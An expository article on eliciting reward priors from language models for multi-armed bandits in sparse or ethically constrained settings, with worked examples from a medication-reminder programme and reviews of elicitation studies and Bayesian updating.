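# Language models as a source of reward priors where feedback is sparse or ethically limited

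## What is a reward prior, and why ask a language model for one?

A reward function gives the expected value of taking an action in a given situation. A system that picks medication reminders, advertisements or treatments rarely has this function at the start, and must estimate it from feedback on its own choices. A reward prior is a probability distribution over possible reward functions, set before that feedback arrives. Statisticians usually build such priors from past data or expert judgement. Researchers have recently begun asking large language models, which are trained to predict text, to supply them.

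Asking a language model for a reward prior makes most sense where feedback is hard to get. Rewards are sparse when they arrive rarely, late or for few of the available actions. They are ethically constrained when collecting them freely would harm, burden or expose people, as when a trial would have to withhold a treatment. A system normally learns which actions work by trying them and recording the results. When that is slow or not allowed, many more of its decisions depend on the assumptions it starts with.

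### Choosing a reminder

Suppose a health programme sends one text message a day to people on long-term medication. It has three messages: a plain reminder, one that mentions the recipient's family, and one that gives the number of days the recipient took the medicine last week. The reward is 1 if the recipient replies to confirm a dose and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward of a message is its reply rate.

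Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) tested a programme much like this in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*. They randomised 60 people with type 2 diabetes to receive either daily texts chosen by a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards by trial and error) or no texts. The reward came from electronic pill bottles. Over six months, adjusted adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the texts, though the 95% interval ran from 1.7 to 27.1. The trial did not use a language model. The algorithm learned from 29 recipients and 5,143 messages, far less data than a large website's traffic provides. *The AuTOMATIC trial* (Currie, Totterdell and colleagues, 2026) tested vaccination reminders, which give even less feedback because the outcome of interest is whether a child gets a vaccine on time.

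The programme's problem is a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and each available action is called an "arm". In the basic version, which Slivkins (2019) sets out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an algorithm picks one arm in each round and sees only that arm's reward. If the programme sends the plain message one morning, nobody learns whether the family message would have worked. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm also sees a description of the situation before it chooses, here perhaps the recipient's age, sex and recent record. Because the best message may differ from person to person, the aim is to find a good policy, which maps situations to messages. In an exploratory analysis, Lauffenburger and colleagues found that women responded more than men to messages reporting their own medication history, and less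 to the other kinds.

Regret measures how well an algorithm does. It is the expected reward lost by not having chosen the best action throughout:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean reward of the arm picked in round $t$, and $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm. Suppose the true reply rates are 0.3 for the plain message, 0.4 for the family message and 0.6 for the tally. Over 300 rounds, always sending the tally would bring 180 replies on average, while rotating evenly through all three messages would bring 130, so rotating has a regret of 50 replies. With contexts, regret is measured against the best policy instead of the best single arm.

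To keep regret low, an algorithm has to balance exploration (trying arms to learn about them) against exploitation (using the arm that looks best so far). Pure exploitation can get stuck on the worst arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If a greedy algorithm starts with the worst arm and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises above the 0.5 it assumes for the others. It can then keep choosing that arm indefinitely, because 0.7 is still higher than 0.5. Pure exploration wastes rounds on arms that already look worse. The trial in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* had a group for each approach: one received exercise messages at random, another received them by a fixed rule based on a survey of each participant's barriers to activity, which is roughly a prior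 that is never updated, and a third received messages chosen by an adaptive algorithm.

### Prior and posterior

The usual prior for a reply rate, which lies between 0 and 1, is a Beta distribution. Its two parameters behave like counts, so Beta(6,4) acts like ten earlier sends, six of which brought a reply. Its mean, 0.6, is the prior centre, or the best guess at the reply rate. The prior scale is how widely the distribution spreads around that centre. For a given centre, the spread narrows as the total of the two counts grows, so Beta(60,40) is also centred at 0.6 but is much narrower.

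To update the prior, the programme adds one to the first count for each reply and one to the second for each silence. Suppose it gives the family message a prior of Beta(6,4), sends it ten times and gets three replies. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(9,11), with a mean of 0.45. That is halfway between the prior's mean of 0.6 and the observed rate of 0.3, because the prior's ten imagined sends carry the same weight as the ten real ones. If the programme had started from Beta(1,1), the flat prior on which every rate is equally likely, the same ten sends would have given a posterior of Beta(4,8), with a mean of 0.33.

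If the true rate is 0.4, the informed prior has given a slightly better estimate than the flat prior, even though its centre was 0.2 too high. (The distance between a prior's centre and the true value is called the prior's displacement.) The stubborn prior, Beta(60,40), does worse because it would move only to Beta(63,47), with a mean of 0.57. It would take about a hundred real sends for the data to count as much as that prior. The choice of prior matters less as the number of sends grows. After 30 replies in 100, Beta(6,4) leads to a mean of 0.33 and the flat prior to 0.30.

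### Where the prior enters the decision

Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. For each message, the algorithm draws one plausible reply rate at random from that message's current distribution. It sends the message with the highest draw and updates that message's counts. The prior is the distribution used for the first draws. If the family message starts at Beta(6,4) and the plain one at Beta(1,1), the family message has the higher first draw 60% of the time. If the family message then gets three replies from ten sends while the plain one remains untested, that chance drops to 45%. It would drop to 33% if the family message had also started at Beta(1,1). As evidence builds up, the algorithm increasingly picks arms that could still be the best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one arm has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, another has 400 in 1,000 and a third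 has 2 in 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

Upper confidence bound algorithms replace the random draw with optimism. The standard version, UCB1, scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus of $\sqrt{2\log T / n}$, where $n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm, and picks the arm with the highest score. A high score means that the arm has done well or has barely been tried, and Slivkins points out that either is a reason to choose it. UCB1 doesn't use a prior and starts by trying every arm once. Bayes-UCB, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes, scores each arm by an upper quantile of its posterior, so the prior affects its choices from the first round. At the 95% quantile, a message with a flat prior scores 0.95 and one with Beta(6,4) scores 0.83, so the programme sends the unknown message first. If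 the unknown message had a pessimistic Beta(2,8) prior instead, it would score 0.43 and the programme would skip that trial, whether or not the pessimism was justified.

Suppose the pessimistic prior on the tally message is wrong. That message's true reply rate is 0.6, while the family message keeps its Beta(6,4) prior but has a true rate of 0.4. Bayes-UCB raises its quantile over the rounds, roughly as $1 - 1/t$, so it eventually tries a neglected arm. Here that takes nearly ninety sends and loses about seventeen replies. With a flat prior on the tally message, the same rule would have tried it within the first few sends.

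The effect of the prior disappears in the very long run. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) proves that a slight variant of Bayes-UCB reaches the best possible growth rate of regret for a large class of priors. This is little help to a programme with 29 recipients, because settings with sparse rewards by definition never reach the long run.

A flat prior is not a safe default either. Russo and colleagues simulated a bandit with three advertisements, drawing the true click rates from Beta(1,50), Beta(1,100) and Beta(1,200), whose means are near 2%, 1% and 0.5%. Over ten thousand runs, Thompson sampling had lower regret with those distributions as priors than with flat priors. The flat priors did worse because they take many observations to correct when successes are rare. An algorithm that starts at Beta(1,1) must see 99 failures in a row to reach Beta(1,100).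 Russo and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the click rates of earlier advertisements in a similar style. A programme with a new message for a new group of patients may have no such data, and a language model might supply the prior instead.

### Two jobs for a language model

A language model can supply the prior for an ordinary statistical model. The programme describes its patients and its three messages to the language model, converts the answers into a prior such as Beta(6,4) for each message, and uses the statistical model for all later updating. Alternatively, the language model can be the regression, the part of the system that predicts rewards. Each time, the programme puts the past messages and replies into the prompt and asks what reply rate to expect from each candidate. There is still a prior, but it is in the language model's weights, and no one can read off its centre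 or scale.

The literature often doesn't distinguish the two. The label for this pairing of problem and remedy comes from *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, January 2026), which sorts more than a hundred papers by the part of the system they improve. Under reward formulation, one row of its table matches "Sparse or ethically constrained rewards" with "LLM-based reward prior and regression". The survey lists two papers there. Sun and colleagues use a language model to predict the rewards of arms from examples, while Nessari and colleagues use one to extract features from clinical notes for a separate model of treatment outcomes.

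By the survey's descriptions, neither has a language model state a prior distribution. The first is regression, and in the second the prior comes from the outcome model. Work by Alamdari, Cao and Wilson does start a bandit from knowledge generated by a language model, but the survey lists it in other rows, under environment and sampling strategy. So the category is useful for naming a problem but only a loose guide to the methods. *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2025) divides the field differently, by whether the language model helps with understanding context, adapting the policy or balancing exploration.

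### What text can and cannot tell about rewards

A model trained on text plausibly contains some information about reply rates, because people write a great deal about what they did and how it turned out, in trial reports, marketing handbooks and patient forums. To predict such text well, a model has to learn some of the regularities linking actions to outcomes. But it learns them as they appear in writing, where successes are reported more often than failures and the people described may be very different from those in the programme. Chen and colleagues caution that priors encoded in language models may not transfer between domains, and that the regret guarantees for bandits started with such priors depend heavily on how accurate the priors are.

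Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, measured the effects of accurate and misleading priors in a simulator. Language models played a three-armed bandit with fixed, noiseless rewards, and only the names of the arms changed. In one scenario, the model recommended clothing to a user whose preferences and climate were described in the prompt. The arms were labelled with random strings, with names of items whose suitability matched the rewards, or with the same kind of names but with the best and worst swapped. The table gives regret on a scale from 0 (always picking the best arm) to 1 (always picking the worst).

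| Model | Random strings | Names that fit the rewards | Best and worst names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

UCB1, which does not use the arms' names, scored 0.15. Knowledge about clothes therefore cut regret by half or more when it was right and raised it well above UCB1's when it was wrong. In the other scenarios, Gemini mostly matched UCB1 whatever the arms were called. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the gaps for the two open models are large enough to be hard to attribute to chance.

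The models were partly steered by irrelevant wording. When Austin and colleagues named the arms with pleasant, neutral and unpleasant adjectives that have no bearing on clothing, OLMo's regret was 0.10 if the best arm had the pleasant name and 0.90 if the worst arm had it. If a programme asks a model for the likely reply rate to a warmly worded message, the estimate could likewise reflect how the wording sounds rather than how patients behave, and the programme could not tell which from the number alone.

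These models were choosing the arms themselves, and nothing outside them controlled how much weight they gave the names relative to the observed rewards. Austin and colleagues tried to control this through the prompt, by adding a warning that names might mislead. The warning usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, but the size of the effect varied widely between models and scenarios. This is a practical reason to have the language model supply an explicit prior and let a statistical model do the updating. A Beta(6,4) prior has the weight of ten sends, the programme can change that to five or fifty, and anyone can work out how many real replies it will take to outweigh the prior.

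## How is a reward prior obtained from a language model?

The simplest way is to ask the model for the numbers. The programme describes its problem, requests a mean and a standard deviation for each regression coefficient, and enters the answers into statistical software as normal distributions. Statisticians call this elicitation and have long done it by interviewing human experts. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, use one fixed prompt that tells the model to answer as an expert statistician and to give a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each coefficient, in a machine-readable format.

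### A worked example

A single Beta distribution for each message cannot express that some people reply more than others. A regression can. Suppose the reminder programme wants a prior for the tally message and has three features for each recipient: age, sex, and the number of days they took their medicine last week. In a logistic regression, the chance $p$ of a reply follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{\text{age}} + \beta_2 x_{\text{woman}} + \beta_3 x_{\text{record}}$$

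The left side is the log-odds of a reply. Age and record are standardised, so they are measured in standard deviations from the average. If the average recipient is 60, with a standard deviation of 10 years, a 70-year-old has $x_{\text{age}} = 1$. If the average record is five days, with a standard deviation of two, someone with a three-day record has $x_{\text{record}} = -1$. The remaining feature is 1 for women and 0 for men.

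The prompt has to cover who the recipients are, the wording of the message, what counts as a reply, and how the programme scaled each feature. The scaling is easy to forget, but a coefficient per year of age is a tenth of the coefficient per ten years. Suppose the model returns these invented figures:

| Coefficient | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Age | −0.2 | 0.3 |
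| Woman | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Record | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A script checks that the reply contains all four pairs and that the standard deviations are positive, then sets a normal prior for each coefficient, such as $\beta_3 \sim \mathcal{N}(0.5, 0.2^2)$. The reply contains no information about how errors in the coefficients are correlated, so the simplest choice is to treat the errors as independent.

The result is a prior over reward functions, because any draw of the four coefficients fixes a reply rate for every recipient. For a 70-year-old woman who took her medicine on three days, the log-odds are centred at 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, which is a reply rate of 0.5. The four variances add up to 0.47, which gives a 95% range for her reply rate of 0.21 to 0.79. Beta(5,5) would give about the same range, so the prior for her has the weight of roughly ten real sends. For a 50-year-old man who took his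 medicine every day that week, the reply rate is centred at 0.75, with a 95% range of 0.47 to 0.91.

Some prompts ask for a 95% interval instead of a standard deviation. If the distribution is normal, the standard deviation is the interval's width divided by 3.92. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) used this format to put 400 questions about population statistics to eleven models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to give three valid numbers less than 2% of the time, and GPT-5.2 failed between 12% and 17% of the time. DeepSeek-Reasoner failed on 89% of questions at its lowest reasoning allowance, because it used up the allowance before it wrote an answer. Most of the other failures were refusals or requests for more detail. Those are reasonable replies to a vague question, so the prompt should probably be rewritten before falling back on a flat prior.

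### One question, several answers

Different models can give very different priors for the same prompt. In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for a prior on the hazard ratio between two radiation schedules for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. This ratio is the death rate under the newer schedule, which uses fewer, larger doses, divided by the rate under the standard one. ChatGPT's prior had a median of 1.54, Gemini's 1.10 and Grok's 1.07. On the log scale, their standard deviations were 0.30, 0.18 and 0.093. A normal prior's weight is one over its variance, so Grok's prior had about ten times the weight of ChatGPT's.

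Evans and colleagues combined each prior with real data on 28 patients, got hazard ratios between 2.68 and 2.74, and concluded that the choice of chatbot made no difference. But those ratios do not fit the priors. With a non-informative prior, the hazard ratio was 2.76 with an interval from about 1 to 10, so the data are weak evidence. A rough normal calculation puts the combined estimate at about 1.1 with Grok's prior and 1.7 with ChatGPT's. The fitted models therefore seem not to have used the priors as listed, and the similar results are not evidence that the chatbots are equally good.

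Answers also change with the wording of the question. AutoElicit, a method that Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi published in 2025, makes use of this. It puts the same question to the model in many different phrasings, collects a mean and standard deviation from each reply, and averages the resulting distributions:

$$p(\beta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{N}(\beta;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $K$ is the number of replies, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation from reply $k$. Suppose three phrasings give means of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the record coefficient, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mixture has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.26, which is larger than 0.2 because the three means differ. If half of the phrasings gave a positive effect and half a negative one, the mixture could have two peaks.

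The mixture widens only as far as the replies disagree. An error that every phrasing shares stays in the centre, and nothing in the spread gives it away. Zou and Liu tried the same recipe with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 60 answers to 20 paraphrases that a model had written. The errors were almost the same from one paraphrase to the next, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, so averaging did not bring the centre closer to the truth. (How to pool several answers without overcounting them is a matter for the next section.)

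### From words to a distribution

In *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025), a person supplies the knowledge about rewards and the model only converts it into numbers, whereas in direct elicitation the model has to supply the knowledge itself. Huang fixes the family of distributions in advance and has the model fill in the parameters. Any two positive numbers define a proper Beta distribution, so the output is valid whenever the model follows the format. Huang had Gemini 2.5 turn three descriptions of a coin into priors, then updated each prior on a hypothetical eight heads in ten flips.

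| Description of the coin | Prior | Prior mean | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | Beta(9,3) | 0.75 |
| Fair, "quite confident" | Beta(5,5) | 0.50 | Beta(13,7) | 0.65 |
| Strongly biased to heads, "very certain" | Beta(18,2) | 0.90 | Beta(26,4) | 0.87 |

The centres are sensible, but the scales are harder to defend. Beta(5,5) gives a 95% range of 0.21 to 0.79, and few people who are quite confident that a coin is fair would accept that it might land heads four times in five. Huang asked only for two equal parameters well above 1 and judges Beta(5,5) a correct rendering of the belief. But Beta(50,50) also meets that requirement, fits the words at least as well and would take ten times as many flips to outweigh. Similarly, if a nurse in the reminder programme is "fairly sure" that most patients will answer the family message, those words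 roughly determine the prior's centre, but its strength depends on a conversion from adverbs to counts that the nurse never sees. It would be better to ask the nurse how many patients' replies it would take to change that opinion, because the answer is already a count.

The choice of distribution family can also lose information. In Huang's *LLM-BI* (2025), the model could choose a normal, half-normal, uniform or exponential distribution. It had to convert the belief that a slope is almost certainly positive, probably around 1.5 or 2, and very unlikely to exceed 10. None of the four fits this well. The half-normal and exponential peak at zero, the uniform has no peak, and a normal wide enough to allow values near 10 puts a good deal of its probability below zero. For beliefs with two peaks, *LLM-Prior* uses a mixture of normals. Given a description of a geyser whose waits between eruptions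 cluster near 55 and 80 minutes, Gemini 2.5 returned exactly those centres, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and a standard deviation of 6 minutes for each cluster. It inferred the standard deviation from the phrase "moderate level of variability".

### Reading probabilities instead of answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi (2026), in *What Language Models Know But Don't Say*, build priors from these probabilities rather than from numbers the model writes. Their method, LoID, starts a sentence such as "The impact of age on replying is" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, 1.1, is the score for that sentence. The average score over ten phrasings becomes the prior mean of the coefficient, and the prior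 is wider when the scores vary more. The same sentences always give the same prior, whereas written numbers vary between requests. The method requires access to token probabilities. Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi used models with public weights, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 8B.

Using the score as a coefficient is odd, though, because the model's preference for one word over the other may reflect how clear the direction of an effect is, while a coefficient has to measure its size. Suppose a model puts 95% of the probability on "negative" for age because nearly every text agrees that older people reply a little less. LoID would set the prior mean at about −2.9, which cuts the odds of a reply by 95% for every ten years of age. Two constants in the formula for the prior scale can reduce this problem, and Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi tuned them for predictive performance on development datasets.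 LoID did better than AutoElicit on eight of their ten datasets, in tests where the training data covered only part of the population. Part of that advantage may come from the tuned scale, which a programme with no past data would have to copy.

### Eliciting a prior through simulated data

A language model can also generate cases and their outcomes, from which a statistical program estimates the coefficients. Gouk and Gao (2024), in *Automated prior elicitation from large language models for Bayesian logistic regression*, have a language model generate synthetic cases, then model the distribution over labels that the language model associates with them. In the reminder programme, the model would write short profiles of recipients and estimate each recipient's chance of replying to the tally message. A logistic regression fitted to these cases would then provide the prior. This method needs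 only ordinary queries, not access to token probabilities. Gouk and Gao report accuracy gains of more than ten percentage points in some cases where real data were extremely scarce, and found that a small amount of generated information was enough for such gains.

Simulated cases can be used to build a prior or as extra training data, but the analysis is easier to check when they are used for a prior. In *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) elicit priors for the rate of adverse events in trials run at several hospitals. They prefer explicit priors to synthetic patients because they consider priors more transparent and think regulators may accept them more readily. A regulator can read a prior before the trial starts and rerun the analysis without it, which is harder to do when synthetic patients are mixed with real ones. Gouk and Gao's approach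 is safer in this respect because it uses simulated cases only to build the prior.

### Stated coefficients or simulated cases?

The choice of method seldom depends on the resources required. Direct elicitation can take a single query, and Evans and colleagues estimate that it takes minutes, compared with weeks for human experts. Rephrasing requires more queries, and LoID needs ten prompts for each feature. Simulation needs a profile and a label for every case, plus a regression at the end, but generating a few hundred short texts still takes few resources compared with running a trial.

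The two methods differ more in how much control they give over the prior scale. With stated coefficients, the scale is a visible number that the programme can change, and usually should, because models' intervals tend to be far too narrow. Across the eleven models in Hobor and colleagues' test, 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. With simulated cases, the scale depends on how many cases the programme requests, not on how much the model has learned about rewards. Suppose a model produces 200 imagined sends of the tally message, with 120 replies. Adding these to a flat prior as if they were real gives Beta(121,81), which would take about 200 real sends to outweigh. Counting each simulated case as a twentieth of a real one, a fraction the programme has to choose itself, gives Beta(7,5).

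The two routes also need different knowledge from the model. A regression coefficient is the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, and few texts report effects in that form. Zou and Liu found that the models mostly gave marginal effects, which are the overall associations between each feature and the outcome. In the reminder programme, suppose the true coefficients are −0.2 for age and 0.5 for record, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6 because older patients are more regular. The marginal effect of age is then roughly −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, so a model can correctly report that older people reply slightly more and still give a coefficient with the wrong sign. On a dataset of Californian house prices, errors of this kind made up 97% of the squared distance between the elicited centre and the true coefficients. Zou and Liu could not remove them by rewording the prompt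 or converting the answers mathematically.

Simulated cases could in principle avoid this problem, because the regression separates the effects of age and record. This works only if the profiles combine ages and records in realistic ways and the reply chances depend on both. The model no longer has to interpret coefficients, but it does have to describe patients accurately, and errors in those descriptions are harder to spot than an implausible number in a list of four coefficients.

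### How names, prompts and documents change the answer

Zou and Liu tested how much an elicited prior depends on feature names by replacing the names with labels such as "feature_1" and removing the problem description. Claude Opus 4.7 then gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave means at or near zero on all 28 problems. When Zou and Liu told Gemini not to answer zero, its guesses followed a fixed pattern based on feature order and got the sign right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

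Names can also override descriptions. When Zou and Liu kept the variable names but shuffled the one-line descriptions beneath them, Gemini's prior stayed almost the same on 17 of the 28 problems. Where the names were uninformative, such as "X1" to "X8", the prior followed the shuffled descriptions, and in the worst case its prediction error was 53% higher than with a standard prior centred at zero. In the reminder programme, if a column named "adherence" holds the number of missed doses, the model may return a positive coefficient even though the description is correct. Austin and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave the arms of a bandit misleading names, but here it is easily fixed by renaming the column before writing the prompt.

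Longer prompts can make the answer easier to check. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) require the model to give at least two sets of priors, with reasons, strengths, weaknesses and a confidence level for each. They developed this prompt by trial and error on problems such as predicting heart disease, and argue that it makes the suggestions more reliable and easier to interpret. A clinician can see from a written reason that the model has misread a feature. But the model can also give a fluent reason for a wrong number, so the gain in reliability needs separate evidence. Longer reasoning before answering does not clearly help either, since Hobor and colleagues found no consistent improvement from it.

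Attempts to improve a prior by giving the model trial reports or guidelines have so far been disappointing. *Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, 2026) describes a system that searches the scientific literature, extracts reported values for a parameter, weights them by relevance to the case at hand and fits a distribution. If it finds fewer than two relevant values, it widens the search. On 24 parameters from ten scientific fields, its priors were no better than those from a single prompt, and they cost considerably more to produce. However, a user can trace each prior to particular papers. The system is also built to decline to give a prior when a parameter has no basis in the literature, while single prompts produced confident but unfounded priors in 11 of 30 such cases.

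Web search made some models' estimates less accurate. In a preliminary test with 25 questions from each of four datasets, Hobor and colleagues found that search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The error of GPT-5.2, the least accurate of the models without search, fell by about half, but there were too few questions to rule out chance. A plausible explanation for the larger errors is that search turns up a figure for a similar but different population, and the model uses it instead of a better estimate of its own.

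The reminder programme would face the same danger. If its prompt included Lauffenburger and colleagues' finding that women responded more to messages about their own medication history, a model might well give a positive coefficient for women on the tally message. But that finding was an exploratory result from a small trial, and it concerned doses taken, not replies to a text, so it justifies a small shift in the prior's centre and a wide scale. *Distribird* would be of limited use here because it relies on published values, and nobody publishes the coefficient of last week's record in a regression on text replies.

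### Asking for something other than a prior

A programme with many past records can skip coefficients. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) train a language model on many people's past answers, so that it learns to predict a new person's next answer from the few they have already given. The uncertainty about that person is then the uncertainty in the predicted answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on opinion polls and student assessments, where past answers are plentiful. A new reminder programme has no such records and would have to rely on a general-purpose model.

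The table lists six requests a programme can make to a language model and shows how each leads to a reward estimate. All six are invented examples.

| Output | Request in the reminder programme | Route to a reward estimate | What sets the prior scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | A mean and standard deviation for the effect of age on replies | The numbers are the prior | The stated standard deviation, unless the programme changes it |
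| Simulated responses | A hundred recipient profiles, each with a reply or silence | A regression fitted to the cases gives the prior | The number of cases and the weight of each |
| Predictions for a given case | The chance that this recipient answers the tally message today | The prediction is the estimate | Nothing explicit: the prior is inside the language model |
| Features extracted from records | Whether a clinic note mentions that the patient lives alone | A separate outcome model learns what the feature is worth | The outcome model |
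| Judgements of behaviour | Which of two weeks of messages and doses went better | A reward model learns to reproduce the judgements | The reward model, if it tracks uncertainty at all |
| Reward code | A function that scores a week from replies and pill-bottle openings | The learner runs the code as its reward | Nothing: the code gives one fixed reward function |

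## How is the prior combined with observed rewards?

Updating a Beta prior takes only addition, while updating a normal prior over regression coefficients takes some matrix algebra. In both cases, the result is an average of the prior and the data, weighted by how much information each contains.

### The Gaussian update

Suppose the programme has sent $n$ messages and describes each one by a few features. Its model of the rewards and its prior are

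$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \beta \sim \mathcal{N}(m_0, S_0)$$

Here $y$ lists the $n$ observed rewards, $X$ is a table with a row for each message and a column for each feature, and $\beta$ holds the unknown coefficients. The noise $\varepsilon$ is the part of each reward that the features do not predict. It has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from one message to the next, which is what the identity matrix $I$ expresses. The language model supplies $m_0$, the list of prior centres, and perhaps also $S_0$, the covariance matrix with the prior variances on its diagonal. The posterior is then normal too, with covariance $S_n$ and mean $m_n$:

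$$S_n = \left(S_0^{-1} + \sigma^{-2} X^\top X\right)^{-1}, \qquad m_n = S_n\left(S_0^{-1} m_0 + \sigma^{-2} X^\top y\right)$$

The first formula adds the precision (inverse variance) of the prior to that of the data, and the second weights the prior centres and the rewards by these precisions. Thompson sampling works as before, except that each draw is a full set of coefficients instead of one reply rate per message.

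With a single coefficient, the arithmetic fits on one line. Suppose the programme wants to know how much the tally message speeds up medicine-taking. The reward is how much earlier than usual the recipient opens the pill bottle, measured in units of ordinary day-to-day variation, so the noise variance is 1. The language model's centre for the effect is 0.6, with a prior variance of 0.1. Ten sends then bring an average reward of 0.2:

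$$m_n = \frac{0.6/0.1 + 10 \times 0.2}{1/0.1 + 10} = \frac{8}{20} = 0.40$$

The estimate is halfway between the prior centre and the mean of the data because this prior weighs as much as ten observations. In general, a prior with variance $\tau^2$ weighs as much as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ observations. With a variance of 1, the prior would weigh as much as one observation, and the posterior mean would be 2.6/11, or about 0.24.

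The noise variance matters as much as the prior variance, and the programme has to estimate it. If the programme wrongly used a noise variance of 2 instead of 1, the ten rewards would count as five and the estimate would rise to 0.47.

Yes-or-no rewards have no exact formula for the posterior, so software usually finds its peak and fits a normal distribution around it. The prior's weight depends on the reply rate $p$, because each send adds $p(1-p)$ to the precision of the log-odds. A prior variance of 0.1 weighs as much as 40 sends at a reply rate of 50%, and about 500 sends at 2%. A prior that looks modest on the log-odds scale can therefore outweigh the data when rewards are sparse.

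### When does the prior beat having none?

The prior makes the estimate less noisy but pulls it towards a centre that is probably wrong. Write $\delta$ for the displacement and $w = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + n\tau^2)$ for the share of the posterior mean that comes from the prior. The error of the posterior mean has two parts: a fixed pull of $w\delta$, and the sampling error of the average reward multiplied by $1-w$. The expected squared error is therefore

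$$w^2\delta^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Without a prior it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The prior wins if the first quantity is no larger than the second, which simplifies to $w\delta^2 \le (2-w)\,\sigma^2/n$. Substituting for $w$ and multiplying out gives

$$n(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2) \le \sigma^2$$

With several features, the same condition holds for each coefficient separately if the features are standardised and uncorrelated and the prior has the same variance for every coefficient.

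If $\delta^2$ is at most $2\tau^2$, the prior lowers the average squared error at every sample size, so its centre can be wrong by up to 1.4 prior standard deviations without doing harm. If the centre is further off, the prior helps only until $n$ reaches a crossover at $\sigma^2/(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2)$. For a noise variance of 1, the table gives this crossover and the highest ratio, over all sample sizes, of the squared error with the prior to the squared error without it.

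| Displacement | Variance 0.1: helps up to | Variance 0.1: worst ratio | Variance 0.01: helps up to | Variance 0.01: worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | every $n$ | never above 1 | $n = 7.1$ | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | $n = 20$ | 1.04 | $n = 4.3$ | 6.5 |
| 1.0 | $n = 1.25$ | 2.8 | $n = 1.02$ | 25 |

Crossing the threshold sometimes does little harm. With a displacement of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, the prior is never more than 4% worse than using no prior. The right-hand columns are more worrying, because language models tend to give intervals that are far too narrow. A centre that would help at every sample size with a variance of 0.1 stops helping after seven observations with a variance of 0.01, and by about 114 observations it has more than quadrupled the squared error.

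Having no prior is also a weak baseline, because a programme can always use a prior centred at zero, which needs no language model. Zou and Liu point out that if both priors have the same variance, the elicited one does better only when its centre is closer to the truth than zero is. Suppose the true effect of the tally message is 0.2. After ten sends, the expected squared error is 0.100 without a prior, 0.065 with the elicited centre of 0.6, and 0.035 with a centre of zero. The language model's answer has the right sign and improves on having no prior, but it does worse than the prior centred at zero.

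The expected squared error is lowest when the prior variance equals $\delta^2$. The programme cannot set the variance to this value directly, because $\delta$ depends on the unknown true effect. It can instead aim to match the prior's scale to the typical size of the language model's error, about which observed rewards provide some information.

### Estimating the scale from the rewards

In an update with a fixed variance, conflict between the prior and the data doesn't increase the posterior's uncertainty. If the ten rewards had averaged −3 instead of 0.2, an analyst should have concluded that the prior was wrong, but the update would have given a posterior mean of −1.2 with the same standard deviation of 0.22.

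One remedy is to choose the prior variance that makes the observed rewards most probable. This probability, averaged over all the coefficients the prior allows, is the marginal likelihood. In the orthogonal case with $p$ coefficients, the best variance has a simple form:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lVert z - m_0\rVert^2}{p} - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the estimate from the data alone. The formula estimates the average squared displacement by taking the average squared gap between $z$ and the prior centres, then subtracting the part expected from noise. When features are correlated, a short iterative procedure replaces the formula. It fits the model with a trial variance, measures how far the coefficients moved from their prior centres, resets the variance accordingly and repeats.

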